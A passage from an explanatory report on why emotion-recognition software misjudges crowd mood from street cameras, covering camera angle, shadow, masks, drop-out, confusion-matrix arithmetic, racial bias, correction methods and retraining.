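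To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 artificial neutral faces, rotated each by up to 45 degrees in pitch and in yaw, and passed the fitted expressions to detectors for eight action units. Any detection was an error because the faces were neutral. With a 30-degree lens, false action units appeared from about 25 degrees of rotation, even at 8.5 m, the greater of the two distances tested. With a 60-degree lens and shorter distances, some appeared at rotations barely above zero. All the false detections disappeared when the researchers replaced the shortcut with the true camera geometry.

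For a face near the middle of the picture, the mismatch depends on its distance from the camera, not on the lens. A pedestrian 5 m from the street camera, seen from 26 degrees above, is therefore within the range where such errors are likely. A level face at 10 m is probably safer. Because a street camera stays in one place, its operator could measure the true geometry. But the experiment used perfectly located landmarks, which software can't obtain from a face 29 pixels wide. The proof doesn't apply to a network that classifies the picture directly, because it skips the fitting step, but the brows still appear lower in the picture.

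The false expressions also depended on the face model. One of the two models Sariyanidi and colleagues compared produced its largest errors around the mouth, while the other made similar errors across the face. A program that relies on the mouth might add happiness where FaceReader adds anger. Human observers can differ in this way too. *The Mysterious Noh Mask* (2012), on the masks of Japanese theatre, found that the features of a downward-tilted mask tended to match those of a happy expression. A buyer therefore can't assume that a high camera makes every product overcount anger, and a correction that works for one product may make another worse.

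### Shadow and backlight

Light can also change how the brows look. Noldus recommends diffuse light from the front and warns that ceiling lights cast shadows below the eyebrows and nose. A high sun casts similar shadows. When the sun is in front of a person and 60 degrees above the horizon, about as high as it gets in London, a brow ridge that protrudes 1 cm casts a shadow about 1.7 cm long, which nearly reaches the middle of the eye.

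At 5 m from the 1,920-pixel camera, that shadow is about three pixels high. Blur and compression may merge it with the brow into one dark band, making the brow look thicker and closer to the eye. This would add to the effect of the high camera, although it is uncertain how much the two together would affect any recogniser.

When a bright sky or shop window behind a person fills much of the picture, automatic exposure usually darkens the whole frame, and the face becomes one of its darkest parts. Noldus advises users to set the camera for the face, ignoring the background, and to cover windows beside or behind the person. The operator of a street camera can choose where to point it but can't block light from the sky.

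Dark areas of an image have more noise relative to detail. Each pixel collects electrons released by light, and if the average count is N, it fluctuates randomly by about √N, which is a larger fraction of N when N is small. If a slight furrow between the brows makes the skin 5% darker, that difference is therefore harder to distinguish from noise when the face is in shadow.

| | Average count | Change due to the furrow | Random fluctuation |
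|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit face | 5,000 | 250 | 71 |
| Backlit face | 200 | 10 | 14 |

The furrow stands out clearly on the well-lit face but is weaker than the noise on the backlit one. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies the furrow and the noise by the same factor, so the face looks better but the furrow is no easier to detect. A wide grin changes many pixels by much more than 5% and can still be detectable, so backlight should hide subtle expressions before obvious ones.

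Noldus gives advice about light but no error rates. Developers can measure the loss of accuracy with Oulu-CASIA, which shows the same people under normal, weak and dark light. They can train a recogniser on some of these people in normal light and test it on the others in all three light conditions. Since the people, the camera and the requested expressions stay the same across the tests, a fall in accuracy would be mostly due to light.

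A buyer could ask a vendor to test the system in a dim studio, but a good result would only partly show how it handles street lighting. The test would not reproduce a low sun that lights one cheek and leaves the other in shadow, or a face in front of a bright window.

At night, some cameras light the scene with near-infrared light. Noldus suggests this for FaceReader if the camera is sensitive to it. A lamp beside the lens lights the face from roughly the camera's direction, which reduces shadows in the image. However, skin, hair and make-up can look different in infrared, so infrared footage creates another domain gap for a recogniser trained only on visible-light pictures.

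### Masks, hats, phones and other people

Noldus says FaceReader 10 tolerates hands, glasses and facial hair quite well because it uses whatever parts of the face are visible. Noldus gives no accuracy figures for covered faces and does not mention masks or hats. The software may still label a partly covered face wrongly, since the hidden part may be the one that distinguishes two emotions.

Kappas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged happiness and disgust largely from the lower face, and anger and fear from the upper face. If recognisers depend on the same regions, a mask should mainly hide happiness and disgust, while a hat brim or a long fringe should mainly hide anger and fear. A smile behind a mask still raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, but the mask hides the clearest sign, the lip corners. A phone held to the ear may cover only one cheek, but people often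 tilt their heads towards it, which changes the angle of the face.

Coverings also add shapes to the image. The upper edge of a mask forms a strong line across the cheeks, and a landmark detector may place the mouth somewhere on the fabric. Alignment then moves and scales the whole face using points that don't match any visible feature.

In a crowd, the most common covering is probably another person. The example camera captures a whole face over the head of the person in front only if the two people stand far enough apart. Suppose both stand in line with the camera, and the top of the nearer person's head is 25 cm higher than the chin of the person behind.

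| Distance of the person behind | Spacing needed to see the whole face |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 10 m | 1.0 m |
| 15 m | 1.6 m |

At 15 m, people following each other at arm's length at least partly hide the faces behind them. The chin and mouth disappear first, so in a dense crowd smiles can be hidden before lowered brows are. A higher camera would have a view over more heads, but its steeper angle would make brows appear even lower. The face detector's box may also include part of the nearer person's head, in which case a standard recogniser returns one set of scores for the combined image.

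### Talking and eating

Pedestrians also move their mouths for reasons other than emotion. Speaking parts the lips and drops the jaw, as surprise does. Saying "p" or "b" presses the lips together, and chewing may press or tighten them, as anger does. A recogniser that works on single pictures can't distinguish these movements from expressions of emotion.

Better detection of muscle movements would not stop programs from mistaking speech for surprise. In the experiment by Namba and colleagues, all three programs detected parted lips accurately, except FaceReader at 45 degrees. A program can correctly detect the open mouth of someone ordering coffee and still wrongly count it as a sign of surprise. Checking for raised brows, which are also part of textbook surprise, would help somewhat, but people also raise their brows for emphasis when they talk.

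A test of how often systems mistake talking or eating for emotion would need footage of people doing either without showing much emotion, with labels from observers who can watch the whole clip. Morjan and Cojocar's compression experiment used a video of a person speaking, but it had no true labels, so it can't be used to measure how often speech was mistaken for emotion. Until someone runs such a test on a product, its error rate on a street lined with cafés is unknown.

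### When several problems occur together

The losses from different problems don't always add up. In the FERA test, turning the face 40 degrees to one side lowered the score by about 0.06, pitching it 40 degrees lowered it by 0.05, and doing both lowered it by 0.09, close to the sum. For faces turned to the other side, the program did better when the face was also pitched, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.26. A buyer therefore can't estimate accuracy on the street by subtracting a fixed number of points from a published figure for each problem.

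Kappas and colleagues' drawing experiment tested viewing angle and face covering together, but only with human observers. If software responds to each half of the face as those raters did, the same high camera could lead it to rate people in masks as angrier and people in low hats as happier.

Sariyanidi and colleagues varied camera angle and distance together, but they used artificial faces with perfect landmarks. None of the experiments in this section tested software on faces that were small, badly lit and seen from above at the same time, like the face of someone reading a phone at a crossing after sunset.

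## How missed and misread faces distort the emotion counts

A face is not counted if the software returns nothing for it, and is counted under the wrong emotion if the software mislabels it. Both errors affect some emotions more than others, so they change the reported mood of a crowd as well as the number of faces counted.

### Faces that return no result

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) measured both kinds of error in three commercial systems: Microsoft's Azure, Megvii's Face++ and Noldus's FaceReader 8. The systems were tested on 1,246 posed pictures from KDEF and three similar laboratory collections, with equal numbers for each of the seven labels, and on 1,387 film stills from SFEW, where light and head angle vary. The people in the stills are acting too, but 101 volunteers rated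 their expressions as more genuine, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the laboratory pictures.

These are past product versions, so the figures don't describe anything a buyer would install today.

On the posed pictures, Azure and Face++ returned a result for every face, and FaceReader's drop-out rate was 0.9%. The table gives the drop-out rates on the film stills, in per cent.

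| True label | FaceReader | Azure | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 70.0 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 73.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Surprise | 74.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Disgust | 69.3 | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| Anger | 76.8 | 25.2 | 0.4 |
| Sadness | 75.1 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| Fear | 79.0 | 26.6 | 0.7 |
| All stills | 74.2 | 20.3 | 0.5 |

FaceReader's drop-out rate was high partly because the researchers discarded every picture in which the program scored the face's quality below 70%. A lower threshold would have produced more labels, and probably more wrong ones. Face++ missed almost no faces here, although it had found no face in 67.9% of the FER-2013 pictures that Suresh and colleagues sent it. A low drop-out rate on one set of pictures therefore does not guarantee a low rate on another.

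The faces Azure missed would have changed the count even if all its labels had been correct. The stills show 6% more happy faces than angry ones (270 and 254). Azure returned a result for about 240 of the happy faces and 190 of the angry ones, which raises the difference to about 26%.

One possible reason is that film-makers light happy scenes brightly and set frightening or violent ones in the dark. On a street the bias could go the other way. Kraut and Johnston (1979) report in *Social and emotional messages of smiling* that pedestrians were much more likely to smile when they were talking. People who talk as they walk often turn towards each other, so a camera in front of them records their profiles. Software tends to miss profiles, so the count would include too few smiles.

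### Counting one person many times

Many systems count faces in frames, not people. *Mood Meter* (Hernandez, Hoque and colleagues, 2012) describes one that counted smiles for ten weeks at four busy places on a university campus. Its cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and the software could not follow a person from one frame to the next, so the researchers averaged over the faces in each frame. Someone who stood in view for a minute appeared in 1,800 frames, while someone who walked past in five seconds appeared in 150.

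Suppose 180 people with neutral faces walk past a café, each in view for 10 seconds, while 20 smiling people outside it stay in view for 60 seconds each. Only 10% of the people are smiling, but they account for 1,200 of the 3,000 total seconds that faces are in view, or 40%.

Lingering and drop-out have the same mathematical effect, so one formula covers both. Let πᵧ be the true share of people with expression y, and wᵧ the average number of results that each of them contributes, which is the number of frames they appear in multiplied by the share of those frames that return a result. The share of y among all results is then:

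πᵧ · wᵧ / (sum of π · w over all expressions)

The count is unbiased at this stage only if w is the same for every expression. Tracking software can count each person once, which removes most of the effect of lingering. In a dense crowd, though, it may lose someone behind another pedestrian and count them again when they reappear.

The count can also include pictures of faces. Students at rival laboratories hung printed smiling faces in front of a Mood Meter camera to raise their score, and Hernandez and colleagues had to remove those periods from their analysis. On a shopping street, a poster of a smiling model could add a happy face to every frame for weeks.

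Mood Meter also changed the expressions it was counting. Unlike an ordinary street camera, it had a screen at each site that showed passers-by their own picture with a yellow or green cartoon face over their real one. Of the people who answered a survey question about it, 97% said the system had made them smile.

### Where the misread faces go

Küntzler and colleagues calculated accuracy only for faces that returned a result. In the last column below, faces that returned no result also count as failures. All figures are percentages.

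| System | Posed pictures | Film stills with a result | All film stills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 81 | 57 | 45 |
| Face++ | 79 | 32 | 32 |
| FaceReader | 97 | 31 | 8 |

FaceReader was the most accurate system on posed pictures and the least accurate on stills, even though the quality threshold had already removed the stills it was least able to process.

For a crowd count, it matters which labels the misread faces received. The published precision and recall make it possible to calculate this. The number of correct labels for an emotion equals recall times the true count, and also precision times the reported count, so:

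reported count / true count = recall / precision

A ratio of 2 means that the system reported twice as many faces with that emotion as there were. These are the ratios for the stills that returned a result:

| Label | Azure | Face++ | FaceReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Happiness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sadness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fear | 0.1 | 1.0 | – |
| Anger | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
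| Surprise | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Disgust | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

FaceReader has no ratio for fear because it identified none of the frightened faces correctly.

Azure and FaceReader greatly overcounted neutral faces. The human raters also saw more neutrality in the stills than in the posed pictures, so weaker expressions probably explain part of the shift towards neutral. Face++ overcounted surprise instead. The researchers suggest that the systems may mistake a speaking actor's open mouth for surprise.

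Face++'s count of frightened faces was correct, although it found only 18% of them. The rest of its count came from faces that did not show fear, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual labels are correct.

With the same error rates, a system can undercount an emotion where it is common and overcount it where it is rare. About 18% of the stills show anger, and all three systems counted fewer than half of the angry faces. Face++ found 15% of them and wrongly labelled about 6% of the other faces as angry. If 2% of the faces on a street are angry and these error rates stay the same, Face++ would correctly label 0.3% of all faces as angry and wrongly label another 5.9%. Its total of 6.2% would be about three times the true share.

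### From error rates to a reported share

The reported share of any label can be worked out from the base rates and the confusion matrix:

reported share of label k = sum over true labels y of (base rate of y × share of y faces that get label k)

Here is an invented example with three labels. The first column of figures gives the true shares on the street, and the others show how the recogniser labels each kind of face, in per cent.

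| True label | True share | Labelled neutral | Labelled happy | Labelled angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Happy | 8 | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Angry | 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The reported share of anger is:

0.90 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.108 + 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.122

The software reports 12.2% anger when the true share is 2%. Only 1.0 of those 12.2 percentage points comes from angry faces, so about 8% of the faces labelled angry are actually angry. The same calculation gives reported shares of 13.0% for happiness and 74.8% for neutral.

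Most of the faces the software reports as angry are actually neutral, so the reported figure changes little when the real share of angry people changes. If the 2% of people on the street who are angry were neutral instead, the software would still report 11.4% anger. If the angry share doubled to 4% and the neutral share fell to match, it would report 13.0%.

Misread faces also weaken the common defence that biased counts can still show changes over time. Suppose the sun gets lower and the recogniser starts to label 13% of neutral faces as angry instead of 12%. The reported share of anger rises by about a point, to 13.1%, although the crowd's expressions haven't changed. An operator who sees this rise can't tell whether the number of angry people has doubled or the light has changed.

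Comparisons over time are safer when conditions are steady and the real changes are large. Hernandez and colleagues put their cameras where light and background were likely to stay constant. They recorded the most intense smiles on the day after graduation and the weakest on working days before the thesis deadline and the end of classes. That pattern is plausible, although nobody checked it against a human count.

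Their smile detector nevertheless shows how false positives can inflate the count of a rare expression. On 178 pictures from JAFFE, it found all 29 happy faces with a precision of 0.69, so it must also have labelled about 13 of the other 149 faces (9%) as smiling. If 80 of 1,000 passers-by smile, a detector with those rates finds all 80 and wrongly adds about 80 more, which doubles the smile count. The other JAFFE faces were sad, surprised, angry or disgusted, so the error rate for neutral passers-by may be different.

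### Why more faces don't help

A large sample reduces random error. If n faces are independent of one another and the reported share is r, the share typically varies by √(r(1 − r)/n) from sample to sample. For the 12.2% in the example, these are the ranges that would contain the reported figure 95% of the time:

| Faces counted | Reported anger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% to 18.6% |
| 10,000 | 11.6% to 12.8% |
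| 1,000,000 | 12.1% to 12.3% |

The range narrows around 12.2%, although the true figure is 2%, so a camera that runs for a month will produce a very stable estimate that is about 10 percentage points too high.

In practice the ranges are wider because the faces aren't independent. Ten thousand frames may show only a few hundred people, and people affect one another's expressions. One street musician could make many people smile at once. In an experiment by Hinsz and Tomhave, over half of the people who received a smile in a public place smiled back, while few answered a frown with a frown.

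The same problem affects Semerikov and Shamoi's climbing-event averages. They took the steadiness of these averages as support for their method, but one network scored all four sets of photographs, so a constant bias would also produce stable averages. The averages also varied more than their summary suggests. Surprise stayed between 0.18 and 0.21, but happiness ranged from 0.02 to 0.085, a fourfold difference.

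Fear averaged between 0.003 and 0.007. The researchers conclude that people rarely show fear while climbing and suggest that this could encourage nervous beginners. That may well be true, but a recogniser that hardly ever returns "fear" would produce the same figures even if many of the climbers were frightened. They trained their recogniser on RAF-DB, where only 2.3% of the training pictures show fear. Azure counted about a tenth of the frightened faces in the film stills. The researchers also note that concentration may be read as neutral or mild anger, which would matter here because climbers often need to concentrate.

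### Errors that pull in different directions

In street footage, classifiers tend to label blurred or weak expressions as neutral, while a high camera and shadowed brows can make them more likely to label neutral faces as angry or sad. These errors can partly cancel in the totals, so the emotion counts may look more accurate than the individual labels are.

Suppose 30% of the faces in the example are too blurred to read, whatever their expression, and the recogniser labels them all neutral. The other 70% get labels at the rates in the table. Reported anger falls from 12.2% to 8.5%, which is closer to the truth, but the recogniser now finds only 35% of the angry faces instead of 50%. If the operator then installs a sharper camera, reported anger goes back up to 12.2%, and people could easily mistake the rise for a change in the neighbourhood.

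When a picture fits every label equally well, a network can also default to the most common label in its training set. So a network trained on AffectNet, where nearly half of the training faces are happy, should label an unreadable face happy.

Real networks don't reliably do this. Happiness is also the most common label in RAF-DB, but the climbing-event network gave it an average score below 0.09 and gave neutral more than 0.50. Blur removes teeth, creases and furrows, so a blurred face may resemble a neutral one more closely. The training shares are a better guide to how a network labels ambiguous expressions in sharp pictures, such as a faint smile. For unreadable faces, a buyer can find a product's default by heavily blurring some pictures and checking which labels it returns.

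### Different errors for different people

The confusion matrix may also depend on who is in the picture. Khan and Stinson tested two recognisers, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, on photographs from FairFace, a large collection that observers labelled by each person's perceived race. They sampled about 2,650 results, up to 50 for each combination of race and predicted emotion, and judged whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face.

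The table shows what percentage of the faces that the recognisers labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were in fact smiling or neutral.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 56.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 89.1 |

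The difference from white faces was statistically significant for neutral faces in every group and for smiling faces in every group shown except Latino. Among people seen as Middle Eastern, 51.4% of negative labels went to neutral faces, but the share that went to smiling faces did not differ significantly from the share for white people.

An unbiased recogniser can produce different percentages for different groups, contrary to what Khan and Stinson assumed, because the percentages also depend on how often each group's photographs show negative expressions. In the three-label example, 89% of the faces labelled angry are neutral. If 8% of the people were angry instead of 2%, and 84% were neutral, that figure would fall to 70% with the same error rates.

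However, base rates would have to differ a great deal to explain the results on their own. In the photographs of white people, 44% of the negative labels went to faces that were neither smiling nor neutral, compared with 11% in those of Indian people. If the error rates were equal, negative expressions would have to be about six times as common, relative to smiles and neutral faces, in the photographs of white people as in those of Indian people. That seems unlikely, so the recognisers probably do make more of these mistakes with people who aren't seen as white.

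Two streets with equally calm crowds could get different anger counts because different people live there. A single confusion matrix for the whole city would not show this.

### Correcting the count

If the confusion matrix is known, the calculation can be run backwards. The reported shares and the matrix are given, and the true shares are the unknowns. With three labels this means solving three equations, which works as long as the matrix is invertible. (It isn't if, for example, the recogniser treats angry and neutral faces in exactly the same way.)

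Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compared this standard method with one that uses the scores. Their procedure starts from the training shares and repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Multiply each face's score for each label by the estimated street share of that label divided by its training share, then rescale the scores so that they add up to one.
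2. Average the new scores over all faces to get a new estimate of the street shares.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) developed the matrix method for any classifier, even one with poorly calibrated scores. The method requires the labels the classifier returns in use and a confusion matrix from labelled pictures like those in its training set. This appeals to buyers because no one has to label street faces.

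Both methods assume pure label shift, with the faces under each label looking the same as in training. Street footage breaks this assumption, and the example shows what happens then. Suppose that the vendor measured this matrix in a studio, again in per cent:

| True label | Labelled neutral | Labelled happy | Labelled angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Happy | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Angry | 8 | 2 | 90 |

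Let N, H and A be the unknown shares of neutral, happy and angry faces. The reported shares from the street then give:

0.95 N + 0.04 H + 0.08 A = 0.748

0.02 N + 0.95 H + 0.02 A = 0.130

0.03 N + 0.01 H + 0.90 A = 0.122

The solution is 77.3% neutral, 11.8% happy and 10.8% angry. The correction lowers anger only from 12.2% to 10.8%, still more than five times the true 2%. It removes too little because it uses the rate at which the recogniser labelled neutral faces as angry in the studio, which was 3%, when the rate on the street is 12%.

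The result shows no sign of the failure, because all three shares are positive and add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A negative share would have been a warning, but the studio matrix is compatible with any reported anger share between 1% and 90%, as long as the other labels fit too.

With the street's own matrix, the equations return exactly 90%, 8% and 2%, but that matrix has to be very accurate. If someone measured the share of neutral faces labelled angry as 11% instead of 12%, the corrected figure for anger would be 4.3%. At 13%, it would be −0.4%. The estimate is so sensitive because 90% of the faces are neutral, so an error of one percentage point in how often they are labelled angry shifts the estimate by more than the whole angry share.

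Inverting the matrix also changes only the totals. It can't identify which of the faces labelled angry are actually angry, so it doesn't help an operator decide where in the crowd to send someone.

### How common the expressions are in public

The true shares in the example are invented. With measured shares, a buyer could check whether a reported figure is plausible. Measured shares are easiest to find for smiles.

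In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Thomas Talhelm describes how research assistants stood at fixed spots on university campuses in the United States and China and counted how many of 1,061 people were smiling. Smiling was twice as common on the American campus. Among people walking alone, roughly 35% of the Americans smiled, compared with almost none of the people in China. Weather, time of day and air pollution did not explain the difference.

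A difference in smiling habits can also look like a difference in anger. Suppose that 2% of lone walkers are angry on both campuses, and that the recogniser from the example makes the same errors on each. If 35% of the walkers smile, it reports 10.3% anger. If none smile, it reports 12.8%, because more of the faces are neutral and neutral faces are the main source of false anger.

The share of smiles also depends on where the camera is placed. Kraut and Johnston's observers watched people at a bowling alley and found that bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did when they faced their friends. A camera above the pins would therefore record a very different share of smiles from one behind the players, even during the same game. Kraut and Johnston also found that pedestrians smiled only slightly more in pleasant weather than in unpleasant weather, so company seems to affect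 smiling more than weather does.

The base rate also depends on who is in the crowd. Chapell, Batten and colleagues (2002) observed 10,419 people for *Frequency of public laughter* and found that females laughed more than males and younger people generally laughed more than older ones. So the base rate outside a school may change within minutes when lessons end.

For *Smile and Behavior*, Kojima, Fudamoto and colleagues filmed pedestrians on a shopping street in Kawagoe, Japan, on one Sunday when the street was closed to cars and on another when it was open. They played the video slowly, zoomed in on 100 faces from each day and ran a commercial program that scores smiles from 0% to 100%. The paper gives average smile levels of 35.0% without cars and 19.8% with them, but maximum levels of 19.6% and 7.6%. A maximum can't be lower than an average, so the researchers probably swapped the averages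 and the maximums.

Smile levels were higher on the car-free day, which may reflect how people were walking as well as how they felt. On car-free days, 88% of pairs walked side by side, compared with 59% with traffic, and people side by side can talk more easily. The program that scored the smiles was made for smile training, where users face the sensor and keep still, and Kojima and colleagues did not compare its scores with human judgments. The scores measure the strength of a smile, so they don't show what share of people were smiling.

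Anger is harder to measure. In *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, people who recorded their emotions over two weeks reported anger on 6.2% of occasions. Of the 660 cases, 475 were slight and 47 were strong. These figures cover anger that people felt at home and at work as well as in public, and much of it may never have shown on their faces. The same people reported happiness on 68% of occasions, far more often than even the American students smiled when walking alone. They also reported some happiness in 46% of the cases of anger, and a single label per face can't represent that mixture.

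*Inter-subject correlation of audience facial expressions predicts audience engagement during theatrical performances* comes closer to a full set of labels, but its figures come from software. It gives average scores for 193 audience members of 0.68 for neutral, 0.10 for happiness, and 0.08 each for sadness and anger. The plays may have made people frown, but software that mistakes some attentive faces for angry ones could also produce an anger score of 0.08 in a contented audience. In that case, using the score as a base rate would build the mistake into the check.

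None of these studies had human observers count angry faces on a public street, so the 2% in the example could be too high or too low. A buyer has no published figure to replace it.

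## Retraining and adapting a recogniser for street footage

Retraining can reduce the recogniser's mistakes on individual faces, which correcting the totals leaves in place. Some methods need no pictures from the street, others need unlabelled faces from the camera, and the most direct one needs labelled faces.

### Damaging the training pictures

The easiest repair is data augmentation, in which software randomly blurs, shrinks, darkens or rotates the training pictures but keeps their labels. A network trained only on clear pictures can lose accuracy sharply on blurred ones, as *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found for pictures of objects.

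*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), which is about identifying people, describes how to degrade face images so that they resemble distant faces. The software blurs each image with a random filter, resizes it by a random factor between 0.15 and 1.5, adds noise and compresses it. Four times out of five, it then blurs, resizes and adds noise again. The resulting 32-by-32-pixel image imitates a distant face better than one that has only been shrunk.

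Degrading training faces more harshly doesn't always work better. The Swiss research institute Idiap compared ways of degrading them, again for identification. The method that ranked first on artificially shrunken test faces ranked last on faces that were small when the camera captured them, where a much gentler method did better. Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, brought by far the largest gains on the artificially shrunken faces, but on the faces captured small it did worse than plain retraining.

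Das and colleagues also got their best identification results by training on artificially degraded pictures, yet they conclude that current models can't handle real surveillance footage. Wang and colleagues trained an expression recogniser on faces of mixed sizes, but they measured the gain on test faces shrunk in the same way as the training faces. Idiap's comparison suggests that such a test can make the wrong method look better.

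Darkening and rotation are easy to do badly. Dividing every pixel value by 25 darkens a face but doesn't change how clearly a furrow stands out from the noise, so the software has to add noise too. Rotating a flat picture imitates a head leaning towards one shoulder, which alignment already corrects. To imitate a high camera, which makes the brows appear closer to the eyes, developers have to turn a three-dimensional model of the face. The network trained on all nine views of the FERA recordings showed that this can work.

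Heavily degrading the training images can also make their labels wrong. If blur removes a slight frown, the picture looks neutral but still carries the label "anger". The network then learns how often unreadable training faces are labelled angry, which is probably more often than people on a street are angry. Augmentation also doesn't solve the problem of posed expressions, because the blurred faces are still posed.

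### More datasets and more general models

Training on several datasets at once gives the network more varied faces. In the twelve-dataset experiment, this brought accuracy on an unseen dataset to within 11 points of what a network trained on that dataset achieved. But Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning with Alignments* that treating several datasets as one can make results worse as more datasets are added.

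Differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with expression could cause this. FER-2013 contains only grey pictures and has a much larger share of frightened faces than RAF-DB or AffectNet. A network trained on all three could learn to associate grey pictures with fear, and then predict fear too often at night, when many cameras switch to grey infrared pictures.

Other methods start from a model already trained on a very large and varied set of pictures. *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP describes each face with 512 numbers, and the researchers kept it fixed so that it couldn't adapt too closely to one expression dataset. A second network, trained on RAF-DB, produces 512 weights between 0 and 1. Multiplying each number by its weight keeps the numbers useful for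 recognising expressions and suppresses the rest.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on four datasets that the researchers did not use for training. MMA is another large collection of faces, mostly of people of European and American descent.

| Network trained on RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW | MMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-18 with CLIP and weights | 73.2 | 45.9 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
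| ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 with CLIP and weights | 75.3 | 47.5 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 57.8 |

The method added 10.5 points to the small network but only 3.7 to the larger one, so choosing a larger network would have brought most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the way they shortened the larger network's output may have limited its performance. CLIP alone doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy on FERPlus rose only to 59.7% when they attached CLIP's 512 numbers to ResNet-18 without the weights.

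*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) starts from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Such models learn to predict the noise in a noisy picture using a description of the picture. To classify a face, the software adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise seven times, each time with the description of a different emotion. The emotion whose description gives the smallest error becomes the label. Without training on expressions, the model labelled 26% of RAF-DB's test faces correctly. Training on RAF-DB, which increased the errors for wrong descriptions, raised this to 90%.

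The researchers then added noise or blur to the test faces, after training every model on clean ones. These are the accuracies on RAF-DB, in per cent, with results on unaltered FERPlus faces in the last column:

| Model trained on RAF-DB | Clean | Strongest noise | Strongest blur | FERPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0 | 70.7 | 38.6 | 72.7 |
| POSTER++ | 92.2 | 35.7 | 78.1 | 66.5 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.1 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 78.4 |

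APViT and POSTER++ are almost equally accurate on clean faces, but POSTER++ fails on noisy faces and APViT fails on blurred ones. APViT scored 38.6% on blurred faces, about what a program would score by calling every face happy. The diffusion classifier is much more robust to noise, but it has no clear advantage against blur on RAF-DB, where a second version of it scored 79.8%.

The strongest blur spreads over 15 pixels, or about 6% of the picture's width if the researchers applied it to pictures 256 pixels wide, the size their classifier uses. The motion blur in the earlier walking example covers nearly a fifth of the face, although only in one direction.

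The diffusion classifier is also too slow. Its fastest setting handles 34 faces a second, so a frame with 40 people takes more than a second. The accuracies in the table come from a much slower setting, although the fastest one loses only about a point of accuracy on clean faces.

General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures can label expressions without retraining. The best of the 20 tested in 2025 labelled 61.6% of the faces correctly, but none of those faces came from a street camera. The smallest were the 48-pixel crops in FERPlus, which are shrunken web photographs. Even a better model can't recover an expression that the camera didn't record.

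### Enlarging small faces

Super-resolution software enlarges a picture and adds detail that interpolation can't provide. Developers usually train it on pairs of small and large versions of the same picture. To enlarge a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, the software must produce 12,288 pixels from 192.

The small picture doesn't determine what the large one should look like. If S is the step that shrinks a face, two different faces x₁ and x₂ can give the same small picture:

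S(x₁) = S(x₂)

A dark patch near the eyes in a blurred face might be lowered brows or a shadow under the brows. Software that sharpens the face has to fill in one or the other, and it will tend to fill in whichever was typical of its training faces. If these came from portraits in which most people smiled, a grey smudge at the corner of the mouth could become a smile. The recogniser then receives a sharp face with a clear expression and may return a high score, although the original picture was ambiguous.

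Rizvi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *AffectSRNet* that conventional face super-resolution often distorts expressions, and they designed a network to preserve them. Such a network may be more accurate on average, but it still has to estimate facial detail that the footage didn't capture.

The evidence from face identification is mixed. Idiap found that a super-resolution network improved recognition, while another program, trained on artificially degraded faces, mostly smoothed real ones. Such smoothing could erase a furrow and make a face look more neutral. *Degrade or Super-Resolve to Recognize?* (2025) found degradation alone more suitable for matching low-quality pictures to sharp ones.

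A clear gain in identification would not prove that super-resolution helps with emotion recognition, because software can correctly identify a woman from an enlarged picture that shows her smiling when she wasn't.

Retraining on small faces is the safer choice for a buyer where it is possible. Like super-resolution, it helps the recogniser with low-resolution pictures, but it doesn't add a step that can create a false expression. A vendor who offers super-resolution should be able to show how often it changes the label of a neutral face.

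### Groups, bodies and scenes

If the operator only wants to know the mood of a crowd, the software doesn't have to label each face. Alexander Tarasov and Andrey Savchenko of Russia's Higher School of Economics designed a method for the tiny faces in ordinary street and supermarket cameras. *Researchers teach neural networks to determine crowd emotions* (2019), a university press release, describes the steps:

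1. MTCNN finds the faces.
2. A network trained on faces of very low resolution turns each one into a list of numbers.
3. The software adds these lists together, giving some faces more weight than others.
4. A group of standard classifiers labels the sum as positive, neutral or negative.

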